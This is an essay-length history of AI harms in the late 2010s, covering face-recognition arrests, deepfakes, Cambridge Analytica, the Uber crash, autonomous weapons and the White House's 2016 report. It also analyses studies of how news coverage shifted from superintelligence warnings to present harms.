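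A month later, police near Detroit arrested Robert Williams, who is black, in front of his wife and two young daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches worth $3,800 from a shop in 2018. They held him for about 30 hours. Software had matched a blurry picture from the shop's security camera to his old driving-licence photograph, and a security contractor who had only watched the video then picked him out of a set of photographs. In June 2020 the New York Times reported his case, which was the first of its kind to become public. Detroit paid him $300,000 in 2024 and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest people because of a match alone.

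There were other cases. Nijeer Parks had spent ten days in jail in New Jersey in 2019. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her for a carjacking in 2023. By January 2025 The Washington Post had found at least eight such arrests in the United States, most of them of black people. That is a small number compared with the thousands of searches police run, but the true figure is probably higher, because a suspect may never learn that software was involved. In these cases the software gave detectives a bad lead, and they skipped ordinary checks such as finding out where the suspect had been.

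### Deepfakes

In late 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos in which famous actresses' faces replaced the performers'. The technology site Motherboard reported on them in December, and within weeks a free program let people with little skill make their own.

The method uses three neural networks. One learns to reduce pictures of two people's faces to compact descriptions of pose and expression. The other two each learn to rebuild one person's face from these descriptions. A forger feeds in a video of the first person but rebuilds every frame with the second person's network, so the second person's face appears with the first person's expressions.

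Reddit banned the forum in February 2018. In April, to warn people about political forgeries, BuzzFeed released a video in which Barack Obama seemed to insult Donald Trump, voiced by the comedian Jordan Peele. But of the 14,678 deepfake videos that the security company Deeptrace counted online in 2019, 96% were pornography made without the consent of the people shown, nearly all of them women. Some deepfakes raised both concerns. In 2018 a fake pornographic video of Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist and critic of the ruling party, spread so widely that she was hospitalized with anxiety. The United States made it a federal crime to publish such images in May 2025.

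### Two days in March 2018

On 17 March 2018 The New York Times, The Guardian and the Observer reported that Cambridge Analytica, a data firm that had worked for Trump's 2016 campaign, held information from more than 50 million Facebook accounts. The data came from a personality app by Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge academic (Owen, 2018). Only 270,000 people had downloaded the app, according to Facebook figures quoted by Nieman Lab, but it also collected data about their friends, which Facebook's rules then allowed. Each download therefore exposed about 185 people on average. Cambridge Analytica could match some 30 million of the profiles to other records and build personality profiles from them, according to Privacy International's *Cambridge Analytica harvested 50 million Facebook users' data for Trump campaign*.

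The story came from Christopher Wylie, who had worked on the project. In a quote that MediaWell reprinted, he said the company had built models to target people's "inner demons". The Guardian's opening paragraph, reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Revealed*, described a powerful program that could influence how people vote. It also linked the firm to Trump and the winning Brexit campaign.

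The evidence for that power is poor. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office seized the company's computers and searched 700 terabytes of data. In its final letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) concluded that the company had built its models mainly from off-the-shelf tools, and that its staff had worried about their bosses' public claims. The firm had made some early enquiries about data from the UK Independence Party but had taken no further part in the referendum. By then, according to the New Statesman (2020), there was more evidence against a decisive effect on either vote than for one.

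Research on campaigning in general gives another reason for doubt. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact has an average effect of zero on whom Americans vote for in general elections. But few of the experiments tested online advertisements, and an effect too small for such studies to detect could decide a very close election.

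The loss of privacy was real whether or not the advertisements worked. Facebook paid £500,000 in fines in Britain and $5 billion in the United States. Cambridge Analytica closed within two months, and Britain banned its chief executive, Alexander Nix, from running companies for seven years. In *Algorithmic Bias through the Media Lens* (2019), Oyarzun Peralta examined a sample of 187 articles and found that the scandal didn't abruptly change how the press framed biased algorithms.

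On the evening after the first reports, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian known to have been killed by a self-driving car. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such crashes, used the car's records to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

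The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software labelled her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was walking into the car's path. Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. The software detected that a crash was imminent with 1.2 seconds left, but Uber had added a one-second delay to stop the car from braking at false alarms. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking.

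Herzberg's death illustrates the problem that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had called validity in 2015. The car followed its program, which did not account for people crossing in the middle of the road. Rafaela Vasquez, the person at the wheel, was supposed to step in but had been looking at her phone. Investigators listed her inattention first among the causes and also cited Uber's weak safety culture. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber halted its tests after the crash and sold its self-driving business in 2020.

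### Jobs

Fear of unemployment had accompanied the warnings about superintelligence from the start. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford published a famous estimate, in *The Future of Employment*, that 47% of American employment was at high risk from computers. Newspapers often reported this as a prediction that nearly half of all jobs would disappear, but the paper does not predict this.

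Frey and Osborne began with descriptions of 702 occupations from a US government database. They and a group of machine learning researchers picked 70 they felt confident about and marked each as fully automatable or not. An algorithm then identified traits that distinguished the two groups, such as how much originality, persuasion or finger dexterity the work requires, and gave every occupation a probability of automation. Telemarketers got 99%, and recreational therapists 0.3%. The 47% is the share of American workers in occupations that scored above 70%.

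The figure therefore rests on expert opinion about 70 occupations, which the algorithm extended to the rest. It measures whether computers could do the work, "perhaps" within a decade or two, and leaves out whether employers would find that worth the cost and what new jobs might appear. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn repeated the exercise for the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, using the tasks individual workers reported doing. They put the share of American jobs at high risk at 9%, because many people in seemingly automatable occupations also spend time dealing with colleagues and customers.

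American employment grew in the ten years after the paper appeared in 2013, but the longer of Frey and Osborne's two horizons runs until 2033. Their estimate, like Hawking's warning, was a forecast that nobody could check when it was made. Reporters found it easier to use than Hawking's warning because it included a percentage and readers could look up their own occupation. The BBC built an online tool for this in 2015.

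### Weapons

Hawking and Musk themselves helped publicise another threat that competed with superintelligence for attention. On 28 July 2015 they joined Wozniak, Tallinn and more than 1,000 AI and robotics researchers in signing an open letter against offensive autonomous weapons. The Conversation printed the letter in full. It defines these weapons as ones that choose and attack targets without human intervention, such as a small armed drone that searches for people who fit a description. The definition excludes cruise missiles and drones whose targets a person selects.

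The signers thought such weapons were feasible within years. They granted that machines could spare soldiers' lives, but feared that this would make it easier to start a war. Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons would not need rare materials, so they would be cheap enough to become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and reach terrorists and dictators through the black market. The signers asked for a ban on offensive weapons "beyond meaningful human control".

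A ban would be hard to enforce, since the same software can steer a delivery drone. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who signed the letter, conceded that just a few lines of code would turn a self-driving car into a weapon. But he pointed to the 1998 ban on blinding lasers. Lasers still exist, but no arms manufacturer sells blinding ones. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because armies had much less use for blinding lasers than they have for autonomous drones. Countries began discussing the subject at the United Nations in Geneva in 2014, but they had not agreed on a ban by 2018, when the first wave of warnings ended.

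The letter does not use Good's argument. An autonomous weapon can cause a disaster by doing exactly what its owner wants, and it does not need to be clever or able to improve itself. But the press used "killer robots" for both autonomous weapons and superintelligence. Campaigners against the weapons had adopted the phrase, and The New York Times later used it in the headline of an article about Musk and Zuckerberg, who were quarrelling over superintelligence.

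In March 2018 Gizmodo reported that Google was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out vehicles and other objects in drone footage. Google said that the work was for non-offensive purposes and that people would review the results. More than 3,000 employees still signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying that Google should not be in "the business of war". They worried that the software would make it easier to choose more targets. They could not point to anyone it had harmed, and Maven was not an autonomous weapon as the 2015 letter defined it, because people still chose the targets.

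About a dozen employees resigned. In June Google announced that it would let the contract lapse and promised not to design AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued Maven with other companies, and Google dropped the promise in February 2025.

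## How far did news coverage really shift?

The scandals of 2016 to 2018 gave reporters other subjects to cover, but they did not necessarily write less about superintelligence. Communication scholars measure coverage through content analysis, in which people or computer programs classify a large sample of articles by fixed rules and count the results. They found that newspapers published far more about AI in 2018 than in 2014, and that present harms became a more common subject. The evidence about warnings of runaway machines is much weaker. Those warnings may have become a smaller share of AI coverage only because the total grew.

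### Decline and dilution

A subject can become less prominent in the news through decline, when editors publish fewer articles about it, or through dilution, when they publish at least as many as before but related coverage grows faster. The table uses invented figures for a newspaper that ran 20 warnings about loss of control in 2015.

| | All articles about AI | Articles with a warning | Share with a warning |
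|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 2018, after a decline | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 2018, after a dilution | 600 | 60 | 10% |

A scholar who reported only shares would give 10% for 2018 in both cases, even though readers would come across half as many warnings as in 2015 after the decline and three times as many after the dilution. If the total number of AI articles grows by a factor of g, the number of warnings falls only when their share drops below 1/g of what it was. With six times as many articles, the share would have to fall by more than five-sixths.

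### The New York Times up to 2016

The longest record comes from *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), by Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, the Microsoft researcher who had convened the AAAI panel of 2009. They searched more than 3 million articles that The New York Times had published since January 1986 and extracted more than 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three online workers read each paragraph, rated how optimistic it was about AI, and marked which of several hopes and fears it expressed. One of the fears was loss of control, which Fast and Horvitz illustrated with Skynet.

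The share of the newspaper's articles that discussed AI fell to its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009, a few months after the front-page story about Horvitz's panel. Throughout the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. But the share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled between the 1980s and the mid-2010s. Because the total number of AI articles was also growing, the number that mentioned loss of control must have grown faster than their share.

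The tripling is based on only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, fewer than eight a year. Fast and Horvitz counted a mention if just one of the three workers had marked it. They tested this rule on a different fear, the military use of AI. It caught every genuine case, but 19% of the paragraphs it caught were mistakes. Requiring two votes removed the mistakes but missed 41% of the genuine cases. If the error rate was the same for loss of control, about 44 of the 231 mentions were wrong. Such errors alone would not create a rise, because workers would have made them in paragraphs from every decade. The low count for the 1980s is a bigger weakness, because a handful of paragraphs from that decade could reduce the tripling to a doubling.

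Fast and Horvitz also trained a program on the workers' answers and ran it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015, where it found a similar rise. In a sample of 100 posts, about 80% of those it flagged mentioned loss of control. This makes it less likely that the trend was peculiar to one newspaper.

Their articles end in mid-2016, just after ProPublica published its investigation of COMPAS. They therefore cover the first two years of the first wave, when the alarm was growing, but not the period when it supposedly gave way to other threats.

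### Ethics and threats rose together

Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, continued the record to 16 September 2018. They searched The New York Times, The Washington Post, the Los Angeles Times, USA Today and the New York Post for "artificial intelligence" from 2009 onwards. They report 2,485 articles, but their figures for the five newspapers add up to 2,211, about two-thirds of them from The New York Times. Three graduate students then coded a sample of 399 articles.

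Chuan and her colleagues sampled articles from each year in proportion to how many were published, so their sample also shows how fast coverage grew. Going by their percentages, it contained 10 articles from 2014, 24 from 2015, 67 from 2016, 123 from 2017 and 142 from the first eight and a half months of 2018.

Ethics came up in 8.1% of the articles from 2017 (about 10) and 26.8% of those from 2018 (about 38). Chance is unlikely to explain a rise of almost 19 percentage points, since the margin of error for samples of this size is about 9 points. The rise came in the year of Cambridge Analytica and the fatal Uber crash. However, Chuan and colleagues noticed that most of the articles only mentioned a general worry about privacy or misuse in the title, the introduction or the last paragraph, without examining any ethical problem in depth.

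In these newspapers, articles about ethics had not pushed out articles about AI threats in general by September 2018. The share of articles that discussed AI as a threat reached its highest level that year. The total number of articles had grown about sixfold since 2015, so the number about threats had grown at least as much. The sixfold growth is approximate because the 2015 figure comes from only 24 articles, but a fall in the number about threats is very unlikely.

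Over the whole period, 34 articles were mainly about threat and 25 were mainly about ethics. The students also rated how specifically each article described the risks it mentioned. They gave high ratings to descriptions of misuse, ethical problems, privacy and lost jobs, and low ratings to descriptions of threats to human existence and "runaway train" scenarios. This fits the difference between the COMPAS story, which included names and figures, and Hawking's warning, which didn't.

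A smaller study had similar results. For the thesis *From Skynet to Siri* (2018), Obozintsev coded 64 stories published by three newspapers and CNN between 2007 and 2017. Of these, 43 presented AI as social progress and 21 used what Obozintsev called the "Pandora's box" frame, in which science gets out of control. Some stories used both. Obozintsev and a second coder agreed about the Pandora's box frame in more than 80% of the stories they both coded, but chance could explain much of that agreement, so the count of 21 is approximate. Nine stories mentioned a machine from film or television, and five of them used the Pandora's box frame.

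Obozintsev also tested whether the frames affected readers. University students each read one of four versions of a New York Times article about software that recognises emotions, which Obozintsev had edited to describe the benefits, the dangers, both or neither. Those who read about both benefits and dangers felt more positive about AI, and the frames made no other detectable difference to emotions or opinions. The danger in the article was that insurers and employers might spy on people's moods, so the result is weak evidence of how readers respond to a warning of extinction.

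In a later experiment with a nationally representative sample, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues did find that people who read a text about social progress supported AI more than those who read one presenting AI as a Pandora's box. Pictures of menacing machines from films did not change opinions by themselves, though their effect depended on the text beside them. Illustrating a restrained article with a picture of the Terminator may therefore have done less damage than critics feared.

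### Most coverage was about business

The alarm had never dominated the news. Hawking, Musk and Gates gave their best-known warnings in 2014 and 2015, but in Chuan's sample, business was the main topic of six of the ten articles from 2014, and science and technology was the most common main topic in 2015.

British coverage was similar. Brennen and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate* analysed eight months of reporting in 2018 by six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements and other industry initiatives, from running shoes to sex robots. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Right-leaning outlets concentrated on economics and geopolitics, and left-leaning ones on ethics and discrimination, all topics that have little to do with superintelligence.

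Musk appeared in 12% of the articles, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. He was the loudest voice of the alarm, but he also ran a company that was developing self-driving cars, and some of the articles that named him must have been about those. The figure therefore measures attention to Musk rather than to the alarm, though it does mean that at most 12% of the articles could have quoted his warnings.

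Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, cited a review of 30 published studies by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues. Most of the studies reported a strong increase in coverage, with mostly positive evaluations and an economic angle. Nielsen thought this research contradicted a common complaint in the technology industry that reporters are obsessed with killer robots. Garvey and Maskal, who used a program to measure the tone of AI news in 2020, also found it fairly positive. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, warned that such programs are black boxes whose scores are hard to interpret. The agreement between human coders and programs makes the finding more credible, although a positive average can still include some very frightening articles.

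### A smaller share of a larger total

The best evidence of dilution comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched 7.9 million articles and press releases from 2012 to 2020 and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. Only 2.6% of these used words that signalled any of four frames: competition between countries or companies, killer robots, a world without work, and an economic gold rush.

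The killer robots frame peaked as a share of AI articles in 2015, when it was almost as common as the competition frame. By 2020 it was the rarest of the four frames, appearing in 0.2% of AI articles, compared with 1.3% for competition. Imbrie and colleagues suggested that concern about military AI had become less prominent, at least for the time being.

The killer robots frame appeared twice as often in 2020 as in an average earlier year, but its share of AI articles fell to less than a third of its earlier level. Of its 480 uses over all nine years, 96 came in 2020, so the first eight years averaged 48 each. The competition frame's 728 uses in 2020 were 1.3% of that year's AI articles, which implies a total of about 56,000 articles in 2020 and leaves roughly 70,000 for the previous eight years together. The killer robots frame therefore fell from about 0.55% of AI articles before 2020 to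 about 0.17% in 2020.

That is a dilution, but a single year can be well above the average. Use of the frame rose in 2017, when *Slaughterbots*, a short film about killer drones, went viral. The frame may have been used more than 96 times in one of the years just before 2020, in which case the number had already begun to fall.

Much of the growth in the total also came from outside journalism. Three press-release services, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, supplied 43% of the AI articles, and a company announcing an AI product has no reason to warn that AI might kill people. The New York Times supplied only 3% of the articles but a quarter of the uses of the killer robots frame. The frame appeared in roughly 3% of the newspaper's AI articles and in less than 0.1% of PR Newswire's. So part of the dilution that Imbrie and colleagues measured came from press releases that few newspaper readers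 saw.

The world-without-work and competition frames, like the killer robots frame, reached their largest shares in 2015. The share of articles about machines taking people's jobs then fell, though it should have risen if reporters had simply replaced distant dangers with more immediate ones. Only the gold rush frame peaked later, in 2018. As AI became an ordinary part of business, a growing share of writing about it was routine.

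Another difficulty is that the killer robot frame covered more than autonomous weapons. Imbrie and colleagues were mainly interested in those weapons, and they linked the 2015 peak to a campaign to ban them. But an article also counted if it mentioned AI together with "existential risk" or "threat to humanity", and articles with this frame named Musk more often than any other person. Warnings about superintelligence must therefore make up part of the 480 uses, and nobody has separated them from the rest.

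### After 2018

In some outlets, the number of AI articles peaked in 2018 and then fell. Nguyen and Hekman (2022) found this pattern in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, using 3,098 articles published between January 2010 and May 2021 in The New York Times, The Guardian and the technology sites Wired and Gizmodo. When the total shrinks, warnings become fewer even if their share of the coverage stays the same. Dilution by other AI stories can explain a falling share of warnings in such outlets up to 2018, but it can't explain a fall in the number of warnings afterwards.

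Nguyen and Hekman used a program to group the articles by vocabulary into 14 clusters, which they treated as frames. Two people coded 210 articles by hand and agreed with the program in 90% of cases. The cluster about government and regulation grew from 2 articles in 2012 to 84 in 2019. Nguyen and Hekman concluded that the press had moved from covering AI as a research subject and a theme of science fiction to covering its concrete effects on society.

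They also searched for words related to four risks. Bias and discrimination appeared in 931 articles, surveillance in 756, cybercrime and cyberwar in 621, and disinformation in 279. References to all four became more frequent over time. Longer articles may explain part of this rise, because the average length grew from 1,003 words in 2010 to 1,394 in 2020, and a longer article is more likely to contain a word like "privacy". But the rise seems too large for length to explain all of it, and it agrees with what Chuan's coders found by reading.

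Nguyen and Hekman's list of risks did not include loss of control. An article about Bostrom's book would have been placed in one of the 14 clusters, perhaps the one about robots in culture, and would have counted towards a risk only if it also mentioned something like racism or hacking. Their study is therefore good evidence that present harms gained attention, but it provides no evidence about whether attention to superintelligence fell.

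*Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis of 7,840 articles, found that liberal-leaning American outlets were more averse to AI than conservative ones, largely because they worried more that it would magnify social bias. The tone of coverage also became more negative after a police officer killed George Floyd in May 2020, although his death did not involve AI.

A darker tone in AI coverage is poor evidence that reporters changed their view of AI. *Longitudinal analysis of sentiment and emotion in news media headlines* found that American headlines on all subjects became more negative between 2000 and 2019, and that more of them expressed fear. AI coverage would probably have become somewhat gloomier even if nothing had gone wrong with AI.

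### When the total jumped again

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Ryazanov and colleagues compared AI coverage in the six months before that date with coverage in the six months after on 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, eight of them American, five British and five Indian. They left out newspapers that charge for access, including The New York Times, which had dominated most earlier studies. They collected 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI from 5,846 articles.

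A program then labelled the kind of situation each sentence described. Linguists also call such a situation a frame, but they use the word more narrowly than communication scholars do. The frame "warning", for instance, includes whoever gives the warning and what it is about. Ryazanov and colleagues picked out the frames related to danger.

Coverage of AI rose tenfold, and the articles associated AI more closely with dangers and risks. Even if that association had not changed, about ten times as many articles would have linked AI with danger. Because the association became closer, the number probably grew by even more. The tenfold figure may be somewhat too high, because the team found its articles through Google, which seems to favour recent pages.

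Coverage in the Wall Street Journal grew in the same way over a longer period. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, counted every article that contained both an AI term and a word such as "danger", "fear" or "crisis". These made up 0.31% of the newspaper's articles in 2016 and 7.70% in 2025, with the steepest rise after 2022. Some of the articles only happened to contain both kinds of word. Shen read 20 articles from each of 18 topics that a program had identified, and found that four of the topics had almost nothing to do with the risks of AI.

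Shen compared the other 14 topics with a catalogue of AI risks from MIT. None matched the category for the safety and failures of AI systems, which would include loss of control. The newspaper did not ignore the subject, since one of its headlines in the sample was "A 'Godfather of AI' Remains Concerned as Ever About Human Extinction". But because Shen compared whole topics, a theme that takes up a small part of a broad topic does not show up.

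Other scholars have measured how much recent coverage is about extinction. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) compared the risks that news media reported in 27 countries. In Europe, 52.2% of the articles mentioned risks to society, 34.3% mentioned legal risks or risks to people's rights, and 9.0% mentioned existential risks. Only Middle Eastern coverage emphasized existential risks as much. In Sweden, *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) examined 74 articles published after ChatGPT's release. Coders classed 16 as about ethics and 9 as about risk. The risk group included a warning that ChatGPT was a small step from a machine that could threaten humanity.

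These percentages come from different countries and were coded under different rules, so comparing them with those from 2015 can't show a trend. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that the attention given to a risk varies by country in every category it tested except privacy and security. But the percentages do show that extinction was a minority subject even after the alarm had returned, appearing in about one in eleven European articles.

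### What nobody counted

None of these studies can show whether the alarm declined between 2015 and 2022. To do so, a study would have to follow the same outlets through those years, count articles about loss of control separately from those about weapons, and publish the number of articles as well as the shares. The table gives the category in each study that comes closest to loss of control.

| Study | Years | Closest category | Why it doesn't settle the question |
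|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and Horvitz | 1986–2016 | Loss of control | The articles end before the supposed shift |
| Chuan and colleagues | 2009–2018 | Threat | It covers threats of several kinds |
| Obozintsev | 2007–2017 | Pandora's box | 64 stories are too few to show a trend |
| Imbrie and colleagues | 2012–2020 | Killer robots | Most uses are probably about weapons |
| Nguyen and Hekman | 2010–2021 | None | They searched for four other risks |
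| Ryazanov and colleagues | 2022–2023 | Danger | It includes every kind of danger |
| Shen | 2016–2025 | AI system safety and failures | It also covers ordinary malfunctions, and no topic matched it |

The studies also give every article equal weight, whether it ran on the front page or as a paragraph in the business section, and whether millions of people shared it or hardly anybody opened it. The number of alarmed articles could therefore have held steady while they moved to pages that fewer people read. The studies did not count pictures either, although a picture of a robot with red eyes can suggest the older story of revolt in an article whose text never mentions it.

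Up to 2018, the available evidence fits dilution better than a drop in the number of warnings. Coverage grew too fast for a falling share to mean fewer warnings, and in the five American newspapers even the share of articles about threats was still rising. The years from 2019 to 2022 are much less certain. Only Imbrie and colleagues looked for anything close to the alarm in that period, and they stopped in 2020. Total AI coverage was also falling in four of the outlets that had covered AI most closely. If newspapers ever published fewer warnings about superintelligence, it was probably then.

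## Why did public attention move?

Any explanation of the shift has to account for changes that came at different times. After 2015, other AI stories began to compete with warnings about superintelligence for attention, and in 2018 ethics became a much more common subject. The number of warnings may also have fallen after that, though nobody counted them.

Other AI news crowded out the warnings because companies had begun to sell AI, and reporters wrote about the products. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a White House report, quoted Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that machine learning was making the company rethink everything it did. IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, said she was betting the company on AI. Business reporters who covered such announcements were not choosing to ignore superintelligence.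 It is harder to explain why reporters who did write about the dangers of AI turned increasingly to present harms.

### Victims, documents and defendants

Reporters covering present harms could interview people and check records, as ProPublica did in its May 2016 investigation of COMPAS, but for superintelligence they had only forecasts. This explanation fits the jump in 2018 well, because the Cambridge Analytica reports and the fatal Uber crash came within two days of each other that March.

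Victims alone were not enough to move public attention, however. A 2013 study found that Google searches for first names common among black people were 25% more likely to bring up advertisements for criminal-record checks. In 2015 Google's photo software labelled a black couple as gorillas. Both came before or during the height of the alarm about superintelligence, and neither displaced it.

The later scandals produced more follow-up news than the warnings about self-improving machines. Hawking's warning to the BBC could stay in the news for a day or two, but further coverage depended on someone issuing another warning. In the Facebook scandal, a former Cambridge Analytica employee was willing to talk, and politicians could summon the company. Zuckerberg answered questions in Congress for two days in April 2018 and faced more in Europe the next month. Investigations, fines and lawsuits followed.

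This explains why attention to present harms rose, but not why attention to superintelligence would fall, and the scandals may even have helped the people who feared it. In June 2018 Metz wrote that public criticism of Facebook had done plenty to raise the issue of unintended consequences. Allan Dafoe of Oxford told him that people could now discuss the risks of AI "without seeming like you are lost in science fiction". In the newspapers Chuan studied, the share of articles about AI as a threat was also highest that year, though it should have dropped if the scandals had simply replaced older fears.

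### The critics' case

Some writers argued that attention should move to the harm AI was already doing. In June 2016 Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher who studied the social effects of AI, published *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* in The New York Times. She wrote that warnings by people like Musk and Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars, and that "this hand-wringing is a distraction" from discrimination that engineers were already building into software. The loudest voices in the debate, she wrote, were affluent white men, and perhaps for them the biggest threat was an "artificially intelligent apex predator", but the threats had already arrived for people who faced bias.

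Crawford's remark describes Hawking, Musk and Gates accurately, and it may explain why they found this danger more vivid than the danger of a biased risk score. It does not show that they were wrong about it, and a machine that killed everyone would also kill the people she was defending.

Crawford and the law professor Ryan Calo made a fuller case in the journal *Nature* that October (Crawford and Calo, 2016). They argued that hospitals, courts and employers were using AI systems without an agreed way to measure the systems' effects over time. They quoted the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who thought that computers already ran the world and were "too stupid" for the job, and that people were wrong to fear they would become too clever.

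One of their examples was a program that learned from hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It worked well for most patients but recommended sending people with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had always sent these patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records among patients who later needed further care. The pattern in the data was real, but acting on it would have been dangerous, and finding the mistake required knowing how the hospital worked.

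Crawford and Calo called for "social-systems analysis", which would examine where a system's data came from, whom the system affects and whether anyone should build it at all. They thought companies usually responded too narrowly, by fixing problems after a public outcry or by consulting future users on the assumption that the product would go ahead. Commentators discussed thought experiments about a robot apocalypse or a self-driving car that must choose whom to kill. Crawford and Calo considered all these approaches useful but insufficient, even together, so their position was milder than the word "distraction" suggests.

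The two camps also overlapped more than the article implied, since people who feared superintelligence had done work that their critics could count as a response to present harms. Crawford and Calo mentioned Google's proposed "red button" for stopping a system that seemed to be getting out of control as an example of what companies were doing. The proposal came from a paper that Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's institute had written with Laurent Orseau of DeepMind.

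Other critics reached a wider public. In September 2016 Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who had worked at a hedge fund, published *Weapons of Math Destruction*. She argued that a scoring system is most dangerous when it is secret, affects many people and harms those it scores wrongly. AI Now, which Crawford founded with Meredith Whittaker of Google, began as a conference in July 2016 and became a research institute at New York University in November 2017.

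Critics said that talk of superintelligence distracts people, but they offered little evidence that it does. Musk's $10 million was tiny beside what companies spent on AI, and most of it would not otherwise have gone to research on courts or hospitals. Experiments in 2025 found no such distraction among members of the public, according to the paper listed in AlphaGalileo's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* (2025). But Crawford and Calo were mainly worried about researchers and their funders, whom the experiments did not test.

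It is also hard to show that the critics shifted the press's attention. Their main publications appeared between June and October 2016, but the share of newspaper articles that raised ethical issues was still low in 2017. The critics probably mattered more when the scandals of 2018 broke, because reporters could then call on experts who had already explained what was wrong with such systems. A count of how often newspapers quoted Crawford, O'Neil and Bostrom in each year would help test this.

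### What the White House decided

In May 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy announced a series of public workshops on AI. It also asked for written comments and received 161. One workshop, in Pittsburgh, was about safety and control, while the others were about law, social benefits and the economy. Crawford and Calo helped organise the series, and AI Now's first report went to the same office, according to Crawford's list of publications. The government therefore heard the critics' case while it was forming its own view.

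Several professional bodies played down superintelligence in submissions to the White House, and MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reprinted extracts. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery complained that the media featured "celebrity non-experts". The AAAI wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, but it also called for a new discipline of AI safety engineering and suggested limits on machines that act too fast for people to supervise. The US Chamber of Commerce thought that fear of rogue AI assumed machines would become conscious, which Good and Bostrom had never assumed.

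The report, published on 12 October, described self-improvement and the intelligence explosion fairly, then concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". The National Science and Technology Council argued that the right policies in the near to medium term were almost exactly the same whether or not the fears were justified, which would mean the government did not have to decide who was right. Those policies were to deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and to pay for some research on the longer term.

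That holds for research grants, but not for every precaution. The rules Altman proposed in 2015, such as human approval for each round of self-improvement, make sense only if the danger is real, but a government would have to prepare them before it was sure of that. The council could set them aside because it thought there was plenty of time. In the report's covering letter, two senior officials called it "very unlikely" that machines would match people's general intelligence in the 20 years to 2036.

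The report cited a survey that gave reason to doubt that confidence. Half of the AI researchers who replied thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040. It is hard to believe both that human-level AI is very unlikely by 2036 and that it has an even chance of arriving by 2040. Many of the people most likely to answer such surveys already took the subject seriously. The council also noted that these predictions were highly uncertain, but uncertainty is a poor reason to rule out the earlier dates.

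Barack Obama was equally calm in an interview with *WIRED* that month. He had talked to Musk, and he thought it made some sense to watch for signs of general intelligence. If it came in three decades or five, he said, later generations would "be able to see it coming and figure it out". Rodney Brooks also assumed that people would see it coming, while Bostrom argued against that assumption by comparing the village idiot with the genius.

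In its headline about the report, PCMag told readers not to "worry about killer robots" (Mlot, 2016, *White House*). MIRI, which did worry about superintelligence, called the result "very promising" because the council had acknowledged the problem and recommended research on it. Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin, who had published a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, was less pleased. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, he argued that underestimating AI's impact had led the council to make weak recommendations on openness. He wanted developers to reveal the purpose and methods of every advanced system.

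The government's next report, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, was about jobs. The White House published it on 20 December 2016, a month before Obama left office, so his administration had little time to act on either report.

European institutions moved more slowly but went further. In 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution on robots that noted AI might one day surpass human intellect, but its proposals were mostly about liability, safety and jobs. The European Union's data protection law, which took effect in May 2018, limited the decisions computers could make about people without human involvement. The AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, would ban a few uses of AI, such as social scoring by governments, and set strict requirements for others, such as screening job applicants.

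Governments are a weak explanation for the first part of the shift, because the share of articles that used the "killer robots" frame peaked in 2015, a year before the White House reported, and most of the European work came after 2018. Governments probably did help to keep attention on the nearer agenda once it was there, by drafting laws and holding hearings, which reporters routinely cover. Even then, ethics competed with other ways of presenting AI to policymakers. Of the three that Schiff identifies as especially prominent, one was economic and another geopolitical.

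### Machines that could do one thing

The White House report described a "broad chasm" between narrow AI, which does one kind of task, and general AI, which could do anything a person can. A program that recognised faces, for example, could not play Go. Engineers seemed to need a separate method for each application, and decades of attempts to extend narrow systems into general ones had made little progress. Readers whose voice assistants misunderstood them could see these limits for themselves.

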